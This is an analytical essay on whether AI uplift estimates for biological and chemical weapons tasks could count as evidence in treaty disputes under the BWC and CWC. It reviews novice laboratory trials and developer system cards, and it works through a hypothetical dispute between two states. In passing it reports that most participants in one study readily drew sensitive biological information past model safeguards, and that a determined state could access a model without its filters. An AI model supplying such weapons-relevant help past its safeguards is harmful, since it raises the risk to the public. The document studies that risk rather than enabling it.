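# Probabilistic Uplift Estimates as Evidence in Weapons Treaty Compliance and Enforcement

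## What uplift studies measure and what treaty disputes decide

An uplift study is an experiment that estimates how much an AI system raises people's chances of completing a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one. Researchers compare people who have the AI system with people in a baseline condition, who usually have only the internet. Much of this work concerns biology, because AI companies and governments worry that chatbots could help people with little training make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons. They bind almost every state, and each gives its members ways to accuse one another of a breach. A state that wanted to accuse another over an AI system might well cite an uplift estimate. How much the estimate would help depends on what it measures and what the treaty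 body has to decide, which are quite different things.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. About half could use large language models (LLMs, the AI behind chatbots), and the rest had the internet only. From the results, the researchers predicted how a "hypothetical population of unobserved participants and tasks" would fare. They estimated that AI help would make success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, meaning AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62. The participants were not making weapons, and the estimate does not concern any state.

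A treaty dispute concerns what a named state did, holds or intends. In 2022 Russia alleged that US-funded biological work in Ukraine broke the BWC, which the US and Ukraine denied. Russia based its case on documents that supposedly came from captured Ukrainian laboratories, according to *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023). The evidence is sometimes firmer, as in August 2026, when international inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria that were part of the Assad government's undeclared chemical weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). An uplift estimate, such as a 1.4-fold increase in the success of novices, does not correspond to anything inspectors could find at a site.

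Uplift studies were developed to help AI companies decide whether a model needed extra safeguards before release, not to settle treaty disputes. Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, have published safety policies under which stronger protections apply once a model could give novices significant help towards such weapons. LLMs now beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but Hong and colleagues point out that these tests do not show whether a novice can get the right answer from the model and then carry out the procedure by hand. Uplift studies use the internet as a baseline because companies want to know what difference releasing a model would make, and that excludes anything people could look up anyway. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) accordingly defines uplift as enabling people to do better than with internet-only resources.

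Some features of the studies suit a company's needs better than an accuser's. Hong and colleagues tested models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This makes sense for finding out whether a model needs filters, but the public may only have access to the model with the filters on. A company can also act on weak evidence. Hong and colleagues estimated a probability of about 85 percent that AI raises success on a typical task by any amount. That may be ample reason for a company to add a filter, since an unnecessary one would annoy some biologists and perhaps delay a launch.

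A false accusation between states can do far more harm. Before the 2003 war in Iraq, governments used satellite images and human sources to allege that Iraq had illegal weapons. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2007) notes that physical evidence and interviews with Iraqi officials later showed much of that material to be wrong.

### The two treaties and their procedures

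The BWC, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention*, 189 states have joined it. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, not to help anyone else get them, and to take measures at home to prevent others from doing so. The treaty has no inspectorate, and negotiations on a verification system failed in 2001. Its small permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, consisted of three people at the time of *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to detect breaches or raise them. Accusations therefore come mainly from states, and other states judge them.

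The CWC bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and is implemented by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which was created at the same time and has 193 member states. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, and a 41-member Executive Council deals with compliance concerns. The full membership sits above the Council and, according to the OPCW's *Conference of the States Parties*, reviews compliance and takes the measures necessary to ensure it. The OPCW says its staff have overseen the destruction of every stockpile that a state has declared, but that does not cover undeclared weapons, such as the bombs in Syria.

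Both treaties apply the general purpose criterion, under which a germ or a chemical counts as a weapon depending on why someone holds it and whether the type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose. Phosgene, for example, is used to make plastics but was also a poison gas in the First World War. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes that using AI does not affect whether the treaties apply. A state that develops a biological weapon breaks the BWC whether or not it uses a chatbot. By the same reasoning, a model does not become a weapon just because weapons makers would find it useful, and a high uplift figure does not show what anyone wanted the model for.

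A state that suspects another of violating a treaty has three main procedures. Under Article V of the BWC, it can consult the other state directly or call a formal consultative meeting of the treaty's members. Under Article VI, it can lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council and ask for an investigation. Under Article IX of the CWC, it can request a challenge inspection, in which OPCW inspectors go at short notice to a site the accuser names. Russia used both BWC procedures in 2022. As of 2019, no state had used a challenge inspection.

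None of these routes leads to a court. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest over its territory. A consultative meeting heard both sides, but the final report stated that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", according to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The OPCW's Executive Council did reach a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons, by a vote of 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Law blog post *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Syria later lost its OPCW voting rights and regained them in July 2026, when the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

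### The vocabulary of evidence

Some legal terms for evidence are useful even outside court. Evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact more or less likely. Suppose a state produces a soil sample from a factory yard abroad, and the sample contains traces of a chemical that forms when nerve agent breaks down. The sample is relevant to whether the factory made nerve agent, but it may be irrelevant to who gave the order.

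Weight is how much the sample counts once the judges have accepted it. A sample that neutral inspectors sealed on site carries more weight than one that a rival's intelligence service took home. The side with the burden of proof, normally the accuser, loses if the evidence leaves the matter open. The standard of proof is how sure the judges must be to accept the accusation as established. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts in the English-speaking world generally require only that a claim be "more likely than not" true.

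The standard of proof, the burden of proof and the weighing of evidence are all less strictly defined in treaty disputes than in court. Neither convention fixes a standard of proof. The burden does not rest wholly on the accuser, because Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state facing a challenge inspection both the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. Revill and colleagues write that judgments of non-compliance depend on at least four things: the gravity of the alleged breach, the source and credibility of the allegation, the treaty's means of investigation, and the wider political context, including the power of the complaining states. A judge would also weigh credibility, but is not supposed to consider the accuser's power.

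Numerical evidence still requires judgment. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to keep their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. American authorities concluded from seismic records that some Soviet tests may have exceeded the limit, while European authorities thought the same records were consistent with smaller explosions. The Americans had overestimated the Soviet tests because they relied on experience from their own test site in Nevada, where the rock absorbs much more of the energy. In 1988 the two governments set off one calibration explosion in each country and measured both with equipment on site. GCSP experts cite this case as an example of differing assessments of the same evidence. The error came from comparing explosions in different kinds of rock. An uplift estimate is also a comparison, and figures from a group made up mostly of undergraduates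 may apply just as badly to the people a treaty dispute is about.

### Three questions about standing

Political bodies mostly lack the admissibility rules under which courts often refuse to hear certain kinds of evidence, such as some hearsay. Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a complaint to the Security Council should include "all possible evidence". A state that requests a challenge inspection must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection if it considers the request frivolous or abusive, but it rules on the request as a whole and does not exclude individual items of evidence.

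Whether an uplift estimate has standing in a treaty dispute is therefore three separate questions: whether a state may submit the estimate, whether it is relevant to the issue the body must decide, and whether it is strong enough, alone or with other evidence, to determine the outcome.

The answers can differ. A state may be free to submit a document that is irrelevant to the charge, and even a relevant document may fall far short of proving it. The strength of evidence needed also depends on what the accuser wants. Persuading other governments to hold talks takes less than persuading them that a treaty partner is secretly arming, so a figure far too weak to prove a weapons programme might still be a good enough reason to call a meeting.

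### The dispute between State A and State B

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these questions. States A and B are parties to both conventions, and a company in State B releases an AI model. Researchers then run a study in which novices attempt a stand-in task, which is harmless laboratory work that requires some of the skills needed to make a weapon. The success rate is 2 in 100 among novices who have only the internet and 6 in 100 among those who also have the model.

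Both governments can describe this result accurately and leave opposite impressions. State A will point out that the model tripled the success rate. Uplift studies express this as a risk ratio of 3, the success rate with the AI system divided by the baseline rate. State B will reply that the rate rose by four percentage points, and that 94 of every 100 novices failed even with help.

A tripling is plausible but not typical. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group finished the core sequence of tasks, so AI had no detectable effect on completion. Zhang found that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but on problems they solved at a computer rather than in a laboratory.

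State A makes two charges against B. The first is that B failed to prevent others from acquiring weapons, because it let the company release the model without adequate safeguards. The second is that B's own military laboratory is using the model in a weapons programme. Revill and colleagues distinguish positive obligations, which commit a state to do something, from negative ones, which commit it to refrain from something. The first charge concerns a positive obligation and the second a negative one. State A could prove either charge without the other, since B might neglect to supervise its companies without having a weapons programme, or supervise them strictly while its military runs one.

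To begin with, the study is State A's only evidence. The novices in it at least resemble some of the people whom B allegedly failed to stop, but the staff of a military laboratory are not novices, and the researchers never observed them. The study would have produced the same 2 in 100 and 6 in 100 even if B had no weapons programme.

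## How an uplift estimate is produced and what it can state

State A's study produced two success rates, 2 in 100 and 6 in 100. Before running it, the researchers had to decide whom to recruit, what to compare them with, which harmless task to set and what would count as success. Different decisions could have changed the rates. The trial by Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site in Massachusetts, is a useful example because they describe these decisions in detail and it was the largest public trial of its kind when it appeared in February 2026.

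### Designing the study

The researchers advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most of the 153 people who joined were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. A "novice" in this trial was therefore typically a student with little laboratory experience who might still know a fair amount of biology.

A computer program randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. If participants had chosen their own groups, the most capable students might have gathered in one, and the researchers could not have separated the students' talent from the effect of AI. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups.

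The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two newer models were added during the trial. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to a whole set of models compared with no AI, whereas State A's complaint concerns one company's release. That release may have made little difference if people could already use similar models from other countries, even if a study with an internet-only baseline finds a large uplift.

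Hong and colleagues chose five tasks that use harmless materials and together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of them (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) made up the core workflow. Participants had a stocked laboratory, a goal for each task and unlimited attempts over 39 four-hour sessions, but no instructions.

Each task had a numerical threshold for success. The researchers lowered the threshold for producing the virus after the trial ended, because they had supplied too little material for the original one to be realistic. They did so before learning which samples came from which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group. A different threshold might still have given a different number of successes.

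The result also depends on how the analysis treats the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counts them as failures, and by that count 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. This difference narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference is statistically significant (P = 0.025).

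### Why the raw and pooled results point different ways

Only nine people completed the core workflow, four in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, meaning the AI group succeeded less often, but two more completions in that group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

The P value for this comparison was 0.759. If AI made no difference at all, a trial like this would produce a result at least as favourable to AI about 76 percent of the time. That is not the same as a 76 percent probability that AI makes no difference, and the trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the much lower rates they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent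 chance of detecting a tripling. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and when success is rare the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio.)

Because completion rates were low, the researchers ran an additional analysis that they had not planned. They fitted a statistical model to everyone's results on all five tasks. The model assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related but not identical, so the results on one task affect the estimates for the others. It also allows for differences in skill between people. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, which raised the estimates above 1. The model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core workflow, compared with a raw ratio of 0.79, and a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this sort.

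The second estimate came with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent chance that the true ratio lies in this range, a 2.5 percent chance that it is below 0.74, and a 2.5 percent chance that it is above 2.62. For the raw ratio, the researchers gave a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which has a different meaning. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. The two results do not contradict each other, because the raw interval includes 1.42.

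The pooled estimate uses far more of the data, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the researchers chose the method after the planned analysis was uninformative, and choosing an analysis late gives people more opportunity to find an effect. Several alternative models gave broadly consistent pooled estimates, which is some reassurance. In a dispute, State A could accurately quote 1.42 from the trial, and State B could accurately quote 0.79.

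Neither ratio measures partial progress. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. The AI group also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Someone without an eight-week deadline might eventually turn this head start into a finished project, but the trial cannot show whether they would.

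### Why studies on computers find more uplift

In Zhang's study, 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval lies above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The fourfold figure is a ratio of how much of the work people got right, not of how many people completed a project. Much of the accuracy of novices with AI also came from the models. On many of the problems, a model working alone scored higher than a novice with AI, so the novices would often have done better by copying its answer. Copying works on a written test, but it does not help someone find out why their cells are dying.

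The study had weaknesses of its own. Ten participants, none of them scientists, did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it. A few people found some of the questions online. As in the Active Site trial, everyone knew whether they had AI, which can affect how hard people try. None of this seems enough to explain a fourfold difference. More likely, the studies' results differ because laboratory work includes things a chatbot cannot do for its user.

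*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, had a similar result. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein fragment, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, only a very large effect would have reached significance. The study was a pilot, which can show whether a larger trial would be practical but gives little information about the size of the uplift.

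### What has changed since 2025

All three studies tested models that were current in 2025. Newer models do better on written tests, which a model takes without a human user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it, reports that the model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.22. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

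Developers also test people, and in 2026 they increasingly tested trained scientists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that biologists with PhDs who used AI earned 0.64 of the available marks for their written plans, about 1.7 times the 0.37 earned by those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. In June, Anthropic reported significant uplift for Claude Mythos 5 after comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. With three people in the baseline group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result greatly.

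Much of the newest evidence has no baseline group. In another exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design ways to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Nobody did the same work without AI, so the only baseline is expert graders' estimate that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

Results from small exercises like this are also unstable. In June, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which could suggest that the model had made specialist knowledge unnecessary. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that in November the company reported an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in which graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without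 AI. The tasks were different, so the fall from 72.5 days to 15 does not mean that the model got worse. On the November task, the previous model's figure was 8.4 days.

Other results are ratings, as with Mythos 5.1, where experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). The biologists gave it a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No one can convert such ratings into a risk ratio. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out how much Anthropic's assessment depended on human-intensive tests like these.

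A developer's official risk category is even less of a measurement. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was being cautious. It has since put GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its biology model, in the same category, and Notebookcheck reports the same for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic likewise finds it hard to tell whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies safeguards as if they could. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would trigger its next category, which concerns new kinds of weapon. If State A cited a "High" rating as proof of uplift, State B could fairly reply that the rating records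 a decision to take precautions.

The evidence that AI helps trained scientists plan their work is considerably stronger than it was in 2025. The evidence on whether it helps novices in a laboratory has changed much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, relying on the Active Site trial. Current models would probably help novices more than the models in that trial did, but how much more is unknown. One of the main obstacles in 2025 was that the models recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and models built for biology have since become better at recommending the right ones.

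### From a task to an attack

A stand-in task is at most one part of a weapons project, so estimating the risk of an attack requires combining several steps. Suppose a project has five steps and a person has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next, the chance of completing all five is 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3.1 percent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60 percent, a ratio of 1.2, the overall chance rises to 7.8 percent, a ratio of 2.5.

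That result depends heavily on the assumptions, as some variations show:

| Assumption | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps at all five steps | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| AI helps at only one step | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| AI helps at all five, but anyone who succeeds at one step succeeds at all of them | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| AI helps at all five, and people get three tries at each | 51% | 72% | 1.4 |
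| AI helps at all five, and a sixth step has a 1% chance of success for everyone | 0.03% | 0.08% | 2.5 |

The third row matters because the steps in a real project are not independent. A careful person who is good at growing cells is probably also good at assembling DNA, so the true ratio lies between those in the first and third rows. The last row might describe someone who can do the laboratory work but has almost no chance of obtaining a dangerous germ. The risk ratio is still 2.5, although the chance of an attack has fallen by 99 percent.

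Multiplying steps together also multiplies the uncertainty. If the pooled ratio of 1.42 applied at each of five independent steps, the ratio for the whole project would be about 5.8. The ends of the credible interval give a range from about 0.2 to 123. The interval's upper end, 2.62, is possible at every step only if fewer than 39 percent of people succeed at each step without AI. An accuser could use this method to get an alarming figure from a modest trial, but the range is so wide that the figure would be almost useless.

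An estimate of attack risk also needs the number of people who try. Using the first row of the table, ten attempts would produce an average of 0.31 successes without AI and 0.78 with it. If the model also led ten more people to try by making the project look feasible, the average would be about 1.6. Uplift studies cannot measure this effect, because researchers recruit and pay the participants. The studies also usually leave out obtaining materials. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether participants could have set up a laboratory or completed the whole project on their own.

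Finally, the risk depends on the safeguards on the model that people can use. Suppose filters keep nine out of ten would-be attackers from getting the model's help, and those nine succeed as often as they would with the internet alone. The overall success rate in the first row then falls from 7.8 percent to 3.6 percent, and the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.15. Real filters may not work that well. In Zhang's study, about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from 2025 models, despite the safeguards.

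Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The model still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology. An uplift estimate from July might therefore misdescribe the product people were using in September. Filters would also be irrelevant to anyone who stole the model itself. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access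 to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

The main reason to study novices is that they far outnumber experts. If AI gave even a small fraction of them the abilities of a trained biologist, the number of people capable of an attack could grow enormously. But most novices would start from an extremely low chance of success, so the group with the larger risk ratio need not be the more dangerous one. In an invented example, 1,000 novices try to make a weapon and AI triples each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, which adds 0.2 successes on average. If ten experts try and AI doubles each one's chance from 5 to 10 percent, it adds 0.5.

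*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology could also benefit more from the models than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 support this, since users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. A study of students would be a poor guide to what those scientists could achieve.

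A related dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as keeping a cell culture free of contamination. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), argue that safety assessments exaggerate how much a lack of these skills hinders weapons makers. They cite people who did difficult technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives for a 2011 attack. They also argue that much of what a weapons maker needs to know can be written down, and that AI models from 2024 could already explain it accurately.

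Making explosives differs from keeping living cells healthy, and a beginner may be unable to follow even an accurate explanation. The Active Site trial is the more direct test, and its results on completion of the core workflow support the cautious view. About 95 percent of participants with AI failed to complete it, even with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

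But the details partly support Brent and McKelvey. Growing cells was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, in large part because they had to choose the right sequences and materials. Those choices depend on written knowledge, and AI models can get better at them. So tacit knowledge seems to be one real barrier among others, but a lower one than many experts expected.

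When people can easily do a task without AI, the risk ratio will be small even if the danger is large. For example, if 55 percent of people succeed using only the internet, AI can raise the success rate by a factor of at most about 1.8, because the rate cannot exceed 100 percent. A low uplift figure can therefore mean either that a task is too hard for AI to help with or that people can already do it without AI. State B could not show that its company's model was harmless by citing a low ratio without the underlying success rates.

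### What an estimate covers and what it leaves out

An uplift estimate holds only for the conditions of the study. For the Active Site trial, these are:

- Model version: the leading models from three companies in mid-2025, without safety classifiers.
- User group: adults from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience.
- Baseline: the internet without any AI tools.
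- Task: harmless laboratory work in a stocked laboratory, judged against thresholds that the researchers set.
- Date: 26 June to 22 August 2025.

Neither this trial nor State A's study contains any information about an actor, a site, a stockpile or an intent in State B.

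## What must be shown for each treaty obligation

How much the study helps State A depends on which obligation A accuses State B of breaking. Most obligations in the two treaties concern what a state did and why, and a risk estimate has little bearing on either. The estimate is more relevant to the obligation to prevent other people from making weapons, because how much a state must do to meet it depends partly on how great the danger is.

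### Developing and possessing weapons

Under Article I of the BWC, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same promise covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

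The words about types and quantities are the treaty's general purpose criterion. The treaty uses them instead of a list of banned germs because nearly every dangerous germ also has a legitimate use. A vaccine maker may keep anthrax bacteria, and a hospital may keep botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms. But doctors give the toxin in billionths of a gram, so no hospital could justify a kilogram. The type can be as revealing as the quantity. If a laboratory altered a germ to resist every available antibiotic, it would need to explain even one vial, though it might answer that it was testing new drugs.

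The CWC is similar. Article I bans chemical weapons, including their use and military preparations to use them. Article II defines them to include toxic chemicals and their precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against poison gas and law enforcement, and the types and quantities must fit the purpose. Under either treaty, a state with a large stockpile it cannot explain may be in breach even if nobody finds a plan to use it.

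The criterion also keeps the BWC from going out of date. A committee paper of the BWC Seventh Review Conference treats Article I as covering new developments in biology and any other relevant science, so a germ designed with AI needs no new rule. But states can disagree about what the definition covers. When Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, for example, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the BWC did not cover insects at all (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, *The INTENT Framework*).

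To prove a breach of Article I, State A would have to show that B's military laboratory possessed or was developing a germ, toxin or weapon, and that B had no peaceful justification for it. The study does not bear on either point. Growing cells and assembling DNA are useful skills for vaccine production, defensive research and weapons work, so a model that improves those skills helps with all three.

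An uplift estimate could matter if B's defense was that its scientists did not know how to make the alleged weapon, because A could reply that they would have learned how from the model. But a study of novices is poor evidence about military scientists, and even a good study of military scientists would show only that B was able to make the weapon.

The circumstances of a study could be more informative than its result. If B's military had secretly tested how much the model helped its staff spread a particular germ through the air, the choice of task would be suspicious whatever the risk ratio. B might answer that it was assessing a threat from others, and A would need further evidence to rule that out.

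Bijl and colleagues consider hostile intent almost impossible to prove, so they propose rating laboratories on four indicators: technical risk (such as unjustified possession of dangerous germs), executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Each laboratory would get a tier from 1 to 4 on each indicator, and an average in the worst tier could be grounds for an investigation. An accuser would not have to prove intent, but uplift estimates would not gain a larger role, because all four indicators describe how a particular laboratory behaves. Averaging is also a weakness, because a laboratory in tier 4 for its stocks of germs and tier 1 for everything else would average only 1.75. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could make it harder to distinguish carelessness from deliberate violations.

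### Transferring weapons and assisting others

In Article III of the BWC, states undertake "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly" the items that Article I bans, and not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states, groups of states or international organisations to manufacture or acquire those items. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* reproduces the article.

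UNODA summarises the second promise as one not to assist "anyone", but the treaty's text does not mention private persons. Review conferences have declared that Article III also covers recipients at the national and subnational levels. This supports a broader reading, although the word "recipient" comes from the promise about transfers, not the one about assistance. Article I of the CWC clearly covers private persons, because it forbids a state to transfer chemical weapons to "anyone" or to assist "anyone" in doing what the treaty prohibits.

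A general-purpose chatbot is not a germ, a toxin or a means of delivery, and its makers did not design it to spread disease, so releasing one is not a transfer of a banned item. It is harder to say whether releasing one could count as assistance, because the phrase "in any way" in Article III is broad enough to include information and software. States already act on the assumption that software can help a weapons programme. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) connects Article III with national export controls and reports that the transfers these controls cover have grown, particularly transfers of controlled software and technology.

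In the dispute between A and B, though, a company released the model, and A's complaint is that B's government did not stop it. Failing to stop a release is not obviously assistance. A's case under Article III would be stronger if one of B's ministries had supplied the model to a foreign government, or had arranged access without the usual safeguards.

Article III also does not specify what the helper has to know. The drafters can hardly have meant it to require no knowledge at all, since Article X of the same treaty encourages states to exchange scientific information for peaceful purposes. A state would then be in breach whenever a foreign weapons programme learned something from its textbooks. General international law is a useful guide here. Under Article 16 of the rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, a state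 that helps another to break the law is responsible only if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances".

The International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (the Bosnian Genocide case) shows how demanding this can be. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia had supported those forces for years with money and military aid, and the Court accepted that the killers had relied partly on those resources. It still found that Serbia was not complicit in genocide, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's leaders were clearly aware, while they were supplying the aid, that genocide was about to happen or under way. The Court did not decide whether an accomplice must also share the killers' intent.

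A published uplift result could show that B's government knew, or could easily have found out, that the model helps some people with some laboratory work, but not that the government knew of anyone's weapons programme. Timing is also a problem for A, because the researchers ran their study after the company released the model. If users can download the model and run it themselves, the company had already given whatever help it would give before the study began. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it continues to help users after the study comes out, and B can no longer say it didn't know about the result.

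Suppose instead that the company told B's government that a military institute in State C was using the model to develop a weapon, and the government ordered the company to keep the account open. The company's report would prove that B knew. An uplift estimate would then have some use, because the Court also requires that the aid enabled or facilitated the wrongful act. A study of professional scientists could indicate whether the model made much difference to people like those at the institute.

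### The duty to prevent and where it applies

Article IV of the BWC requires each state, in accordance with its constitutional processes, to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the activities that Article I forbids the state itself. The duty applies within a state's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. State A would have to identify a necessary measure that B failed to take. Depending on how one reads the article, A might also have to show that someone under B's jurisdiction then made or acquired a weapon.

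The geographical limit makes A's case harder. If somebody in State C uses the model to make a biological weapon there, the weapon is outside B's territory and probably outside its jurisdiction and control, even though B's company supplied the model. Article IV makes C responsible for preventing this. Article III does not clearly cover the case, because the user is a private person and B's government did not help. If anyone in the world can use the model, most of the risk it creates is therefore in places where Article IV does not clearly require B to prevent weapons from being made.

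A has more to rely on under the CWC. Article VI requires states to adopt the necessary measures "to ensure" that people under their jurisdiction use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. Article VII requires them to prohibit people and companies on their territory, including through criminal law, from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. That includes helping anyone make chemical weapons, so B must forbid its companies to help weapons makers at home or abroad. But if B already has such a law, A would have to argue that the law is insufficient without specific rules for AI models. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted "ensure" in another treaty as requiring a state's best efforts, not a guaranteed result.

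### The 2007 judgment on prevention

Neither convention specifies how great a danger must be before a state has to act, or how much the state must then do. The fullest judicial account of a duty to prevent comes from the Bosnian Genocide case, in which the International Court of Justice cleared Serbia of complicity but found that it had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide.

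The duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, "of the existence of a serious risk" that others will commit it. The state does not need to be certain. It must then use all the means reasonably available to it. What this requires depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned, which varies with its distance from the events, its links with those people and what international law allows it to do. A state that has done everything it reasonably could is not responsible if the genocide happens anyway.

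A state that has done too little cannot defend itself by proving that a greater effort would also have failed. The Court reasoned that several states acting together might have succeeded where one could not. On that reasoning, B would still have to take measures of its own even if, as it is likely to argue, people could have used similar AI models from other countries.

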